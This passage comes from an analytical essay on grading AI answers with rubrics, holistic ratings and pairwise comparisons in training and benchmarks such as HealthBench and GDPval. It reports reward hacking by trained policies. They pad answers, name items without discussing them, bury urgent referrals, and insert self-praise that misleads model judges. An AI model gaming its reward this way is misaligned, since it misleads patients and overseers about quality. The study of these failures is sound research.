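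With Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench from 10.6 with ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Dr. GRPO did slightly better, at 13.3, but it also changes how training treats answer length, so its result does not isolate the effect of dropping the standard deviation. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once.

Retraining the original model with the final version of the rubric from the start produced a score of only 9.0. One explanation is that the final criteria suited a policy that had already learned the basics. If so, developers need to adjust the rubric to the policy's current level rather than start with the hardest one they can write.

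### Whether the model has surpassed the rubric's author

A policy can get full marks on every answer without being better than whoever wrote the rubric, and this is usually what has happened. Qwen3-4B saturated 36% of its medical criteria but completely failed another 25%, so it was hardly better at medicine than the people who wrote the rubric. In RACE, the policy wrote the rubric itself, so Qwen3-8B could get full marks by writing an easy one. Some tasks also have a correct answer that nobody can improve on, such as 144 for the area of a rectangle.

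A more direct test is to ask experts to improve the model's answers, as OpenAI did when it introduced HealthBench in 2025. Physicians who saw answers from the company's 2024 models wrote better ones, but on average they did not improve on answers from its April 2025 models. This is evidence that physicians working alone could no longer write better answers of this kind, at least as measured by the rubrics. It doesn't show that the models had surpassed the rubrics' authors, who were also physicians. The best of the new models, o3, scored only about 60%, so its answers lacked many things the authors had listed. An expert may know what a good answer needs without managing to include it all in one draft. The physicians may also have made improvements that the rubrics didn't cover.

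Later evidence suggests that one of those improvements might be brevity. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised a language model's answers to patients' questions. Most made few changes, but on average they cut the answers from 356 characters to 264. A shorter answer may be easier for a patient to follow, but a rubric that counts facts would give no credit for the cut and might deduct marks.

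*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google system with clinicians in 60 simulated consultations. Both questioned patients and drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan for a senior physician to approve. Independent physicians rated the system's work higher on most measures. But the doctors in the comparison had less than five years of independent practice and worked under unfamiliar restrictions, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The physicians who write rubrics may have much more experience.

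Two studies compare people and models as rubric writers. In *RubricBench* (2026), model judges were about 85% accurate with human-written rubrics but, at best, only in the high 50s with their own. The benchmark measures agreement with human standards, which gives human authors an advantage. *Writer-R1* (2026) used rubrics as feedback for revising writing. Criteria from the model Kimi K2 led to slightly higher scores than human-curated ones for three versions of DeepSeek's model, for example 0.855 against 0.824, while human criteria worked better for another model. A model scored the revised texts and may have shared Kimi K2's preferences. These comparisons include models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may write better rubrics.

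Developers could test for surpassing more directly by taking a sample of prompts on which every answer got full marks and returning those answers to the experts who wrote the rubric. Other experts would first confirm that the answers met the criteria. The rubric writers would then try to add criteria that mattered to the patient and that some of the answers failed. If they succeeded, the old rubric was too easy. If they repeatedly couldn't, either the answers had little left to improve or the writers could no longer see what would make them better. A writer who can't come up with a new criterion might still be able to say which of two answers is better.

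## Holistic and pairwise grading of AI work

AI developers have borrowed several of the remedies examiners use when a checklist misses what makes work good. They ask judges to rate answers holistically or compare them in pairs, or they turn the differences between strong answers into new criteria. But a policy in training gets thousands of attempts to score well with the same judge, whereas an exam candidate usually meets an examiner once.

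### Summing the criteria or judging the whole

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote criteria, labelling each essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the summed version, GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. In the holistic version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

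One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table scores two imaginary answers using a simplified version of the rubric with the study's weights. Answer A recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

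| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends the safe dose | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sets out the calculation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's figures | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Warns of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

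Answer A gets a reward of 0.51 and Answer B gets 0.49, although A recommends about five times the safe dose. A scores higher by collecting many small marks, just as the student outscored the doctor at the headache station. A holistic judge could rate A at 2 and B at 7 if it treats the dose as the most important factor.

The holistic version did best overall. Compared with a policy whose judge rated answers without a rubric, its policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These figures measure the benefit of having a rubric, not how much better holistic scoring did than summing. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to developers.

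*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the choice more directly by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how the reward combined them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on each prompt's own criteria, the kind of score that training is meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

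| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Holistic rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

Training on summed scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Training on holistic ratings did better on both measures and recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness, but the resulting policy still scored 17 points below the untrained model on that measure. The untrained model's higher appropriateness score doesn't show that it gives better medical answers overall, because its cautious answers left out most of what the prompts' own criteria required. A model judge produced all these scores, and no clinicians checked the trained policies' answers.

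Holistic rating also had a smaller advantage outside medicine and general dialogue. In science, where the criteria require derivations, it raised appropriateness by at most 3.2 points over summing. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, raised it by 7.5 points. ProRubric sorts the criteria into a few groups, rewrites each group as one description, and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

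Even correct verdicts can add up to a misleading total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally when a judge reports the probability that an answer meets each criterion instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.05 to 0.95 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts 4.5 times as much. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) compares simple sums with rules that make the credit for one criterion depend on others. In the bicarbonate example, such a rule could withhold the marks for the calculation unless the answer also gave a safe dose.

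### Blind comparison with a human expert

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses no criterion scores in its main measure. The benchmark, built at OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished piece for each, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

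For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked a model's work against the human's without being told which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first among seven models in the September 2025 results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons and preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%.

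The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles. Graders rated Claude especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. A single win rate does not show this difference, just as a mark of 85 does not show an essay's particular strengths.

Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They still recommend human graders, but the automated grader is a usable, cheap substitute.

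If there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better work with the same probability, that probability must be about 82% for two experts to agree 71% of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of individual verdicts, or 92% if a majority of three experts decided each comparison. The true limit is probably higher, because experts make fewer mistakes when one piece is much better. Still, grading errors can keep a model's win rate below 100% however good its work is.

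### The ceiling of a fixed comparator

Patwardhan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the benchmark has no upper limit, because they measure win rates and could replace the human work with that of increasingly strong models. But a win rate against one fixed human answer has an upper limit. The table converts win rates into logits, the units of the pairwise model used in comparative judgement. The conversion treats each of the 220 tasks as a single decision without ties.

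| Win rate | Tasks won | Lead over the human work (logits) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 165 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 209 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 218 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 220 | No finite value | None |

Models with win rates of 95% and 99% are 1.7 logits apart but differ by only about nine tasks. The same gap in logits starting from 50% would be a difference of 75 tasks. Seven of their predecessors and rivals from 2025 were far below this range, but newer models will get closer to it, and the benchmark will become worse at telling them apart.

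Comparing the two AI models directly with each other would make the difference between them visible again. If the pairwise model holds, the stronger AI should beat the weaker one on 84% of tasks, or 185 of 220. The standard error of the gap would be about 0.18 logits, compared with 0.75 when the gap is calculated from their separate results against the human. Experts would also need to grade only half as many comparisons.

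This loses the connection to human work, because one model could beat another 84% of the time whether both were excellent or both were useless. Replacing the human work with a strong model's, as Patwardhan and colleagues suggest, raises the ceiling, but a developer has to compare the new standard with the old one to keep the scale continuous. If the new standard beats the human 95% of the time and a later model beats the new standard 75% of the time, the later model is 2.9 plus 1.1, or 4.0, logits above the human.

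Such calculations work only if all the judges' preferences fit on one scale, and they may not. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and had GPT-5.2 compare the stories. The trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons. The original had beaten the larger Qwen3-14B in only 1.8%, so the pairwise model predicts that the trained model would beat Qwen3-14B about 5% of the time, but it won 27.9%. Each of these evaluations used only 40 pairs of stories, so the 1.8% is imprecise, but even if the original's true win rate were 5%, the predicted rate for the trained model would be only 13%. A developer who needs to know how two models compare should therefore compare them directly where possible.

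### Pairwise rewards in training

Pairwise comparison can also supply the reward during training. In the method Motwani and colleagues propose, a frozen copy of the original model compares eight stories written for the same prompt, two at a time, on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. The method adds a new criterion every 100 training steps and gives the newest one half the weight.

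| Reward | Curriculum of criteria | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | No | 57.5% |
| Pairwise | No | 69.6% |
| Absolute score | Yes | 55.7% |
| Pairwise | Yes | 73.9% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain in fiction. Three professional annotators also preferred the final model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, so GPT-5.2 was not the only judge to find an improvement. On HealthBench, by contrast, the curriculum with absolute scores raised the overall score by 13.4%, and adding pairwise rewards increased that gain only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can check directly whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but has more trouble giving a plot a numerical score.

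A pairwise reward also still distinguishes between answers when they all meet a criterion, because each comparison has a winner. That is useful if the winner is better. If eight stories are equally good and the judge chooses at random, their rewards will have a standard deviation of about 0.19, all of it noise. *Open Rubric System* (2026) therefore lets its judge answer "Same". It finds that judges give this answer much more often in training than on benchmarks, because answers from one policy resemble each other.

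Pairwise grading also requires many comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a judge using 13 criteria must make 364 comparisons for one prompt. The verdicts are also less informative. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a developer can infer which answer is preferable from scores on each criterion, but cannot infer from a preference which criteria either answer met.

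### Criteria drawn from strong answers

A developer can use comparison to improve the rubric and then go on scoring answers against it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start with a mathematical argument that the rubric needs to be accurate about the best answers. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

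A smaller β lets the trained policy move further from the starting policy. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers make up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half make up less than 1%. Ranking errors among poor answers therefore do little damage, but errors among excellent answers misdirect the whole policy. Excellent answers are also the most likely to tie on full marks, which leaves the rubric unable to rank them.

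To separate strong answers, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two of them with the current rubric and asked it to turn the differences between the answers into new or sharper criteria. In the iterative version, they used the revised rubric to pick the next two answers from the top of the pool. For one patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the answers met that criterion.

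The researchers then checked how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% after four pairs of strong answers. It was 47.9% when the pairs came from a wider range of models. Ties count as errors, so a figure below 50% can still be better than guessing.

In health, the policy's win rate against a stronger version of the same model rose from 21.7% to 34.4% with the more varied pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the wins, so the rise in the HealthBench score from 30.0 to 35.1 is more independent evidence. Using a pair of merely good answers gave a HealthBench score of 29.1, slightly worse than not revising the rubric. Quality still declined in long training runs, but the decline began later.

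This is like a marker finding that a history essay has exposed a mistake in the population figures, a quality her rubric doesn't mention. In both cases, the assessor learns from the work what to look for. The marker decides whether to change one student's grade, whereas a developer can apply the new criterion to every later answer to the same prompt. Applying it to every answer is fairer, but a trivial criterion will also do more damage than one eccentric grade.

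The method also requires a source of strong answers. Zhang and colleagues used answers from more capable models, much as Stanley used a harder test designed for older students. A developer training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to draw on.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, rely less on outside answers. During training, o3-mini compares the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and writes criteria for the differences. On expert questions in science and mathematics, this raised the policy's win rate from 51.8% with fixed human rubrics to 56.5% or 61.0%, depending on which earlier version supplied the answers. The win rate was 57.1% when o3-mini wrote criteria from single answers, so comparison was not clearly better on that measure, though it was on GPQA-Diamond.

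In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards marks for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they present as a desirable point that the rubric overlooks. The claim is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion that rewarded it would train the policy to repeat the mistake, which a second reader who knew some chemistry would have caught.

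### One examination or thousands of attempts

A student may gain a mark or two by writing a long answer for an examiner who likes length, but a policy can learn that preference and use it every time. The medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 153,600 graded attempts. Random errors by the judge tend to cancel out over that many attempts, but a consistent bias does not.

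Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. In a group with four long and four short answers, the long ones will win 56% of their comparisons on average and the short ones 44%. This bias would be a small unfairness in a single examination, but in training, every such group pushes the policy towards longer answers, although length adds nothing to their quality.

Results on AlpacaEval, which uses a model judge to compare answers with those of a reference model, suggest that something like this happens. Rezaei and colleagues report both the raw win rate and one statistically adjusted for length.

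| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| New criteria from the initial policy's answers | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria from the previous policy's answers | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but the rate did not rise after adjusting for length. Adding criteria during training raised the adjusted rate by two or three points. Some of the extra length may have been useful to readers, in which case the adjustment corrects too much, but quality is unlikely to have tracked length so closely.

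Policies also learn cruder tricks. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a policy began to praise its own answers with sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant", and this often misled the judge. A human examiner would probably dismiss such praise the first time, and would certainly notice the pattern by the hundredth script.

Excessive length is often only a symptom of what makes an answer poor. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical answers became four times as long after the model was trained on summed criteria. Told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. But when the researchers retrained the model with a tighter limit that made answers 42% shorter, appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

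Editing the untrained model's answers helped identify what the policy was exploiting. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The policy learned to exploit the reward quickly. In a repeat run, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

Training a model on even a sensible criterion for long enough can make its work worse. Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Their method therefore changes the criteria on a schedule, which limits how far the model can exploit any one of them. The model could still exploit a bias that affects the judge's scores on every criterion.

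Schools also adapt to examiners, as AP English teachers have adapted to the sophistication point, but candidates and policies differ partly in how fast this happens. Teachers take years to adapt and share what they learn imperfectly, so examiners have time to notice a routine and rewrite the guidance. A policy can learn everything a rubric rewards between two of a developer's checks.

GDPval is less exposed, because Patwardhan and colleagues used the experts' comparisons to evaluate finished models. But they found that a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and fix its formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Although tidy slides are part of good professional work, polish might be an easier way to win than better analysis if a developer trained a model against the automated grader. An expert who spends an hour grading seven hours' work may also miss an error deep in a spreadsheet.

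### When the judge cannot recognise the better answer

All these methods help a judge who can see that one answer is better but has no way to record the difference. Holistic rating removes the fixed weights, and comparison removes the maximum score. Neither helps a judge who doesn't know that the full bicarbonate dose is dangerous, or that limewater reacts with more than one gas.

Judges can pick the better answer even if they couldn't produce it themselves. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models write several stories and choose their own favourite by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single random attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. A judge can therefore help train a model to write somewhat better than the judge usually does. The experiment can't show how much better, because it relied on a stronger model to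 decide which stories were better.

New criteria can help more when someone else understands what the judge has missed. A specialist could add the history essay's discovery about the clerks to the rubric, and a marker with no training in history could then check for it. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the weakest of four judge models gained the most from having a rubric. The policy trained with that judge scored 26.7% on HealthBench when the judge had a rubric and 22.0% when it did not. In another experiment, rubrics written with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without it. The extra knowledge came from the reference answer, so this remedy also fails when no available expert or model has identified the improvement.

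Disagreement between judge models, like disagreement between essay judges, can at least reveal a problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when two models compared answers to science questions without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. The two judges may apply different criteria, or one may be unable to recognise the better answers. Using a third model to break the tie would not show which explanation is correct.

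### Waiting for the outcome

For some work, later outcomes can settle disagreements that judges cannot. Graders can compare a sales forecast with actual sales at the end of the quarter, or a diagnosis with a later test result. Outcomes can also show that an answer was correct even though every expert rejected it. For example, patients' records could show that a model was right when it disagreed with a script concordance panel.

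In most professional work, as in medical treatment, nobody sees how the rejected version would have turned out. A developer could assign marketing plans to similar companies at random, but outcomes depend on many things besides the plan. If better plans raised the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a trial would need about 1,560 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GDPval needed only 220 tasks because its graders judged the work itself.

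Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure, and that outcome can leave out things that matter, just as a rubric can. For example, a plan may raise this quarter's sales by misleading customers who won't come back. Training a policy on quarterly sales would reward such plans, and each reward would take three months to arrive.

Outcomes are therefore more practical for checking judges than for replacing them. Suppose experts compare two forecasts for each of 400 products before the sales figures arrive. If the forecast they preferred is closer to actual sales for 300 products, their judgement is worth using for similar forecasts. If it is closer for only 200, they did no better than chance, and a model trained on their preferences would learn to write forecasts that look convincing without being more accurate.
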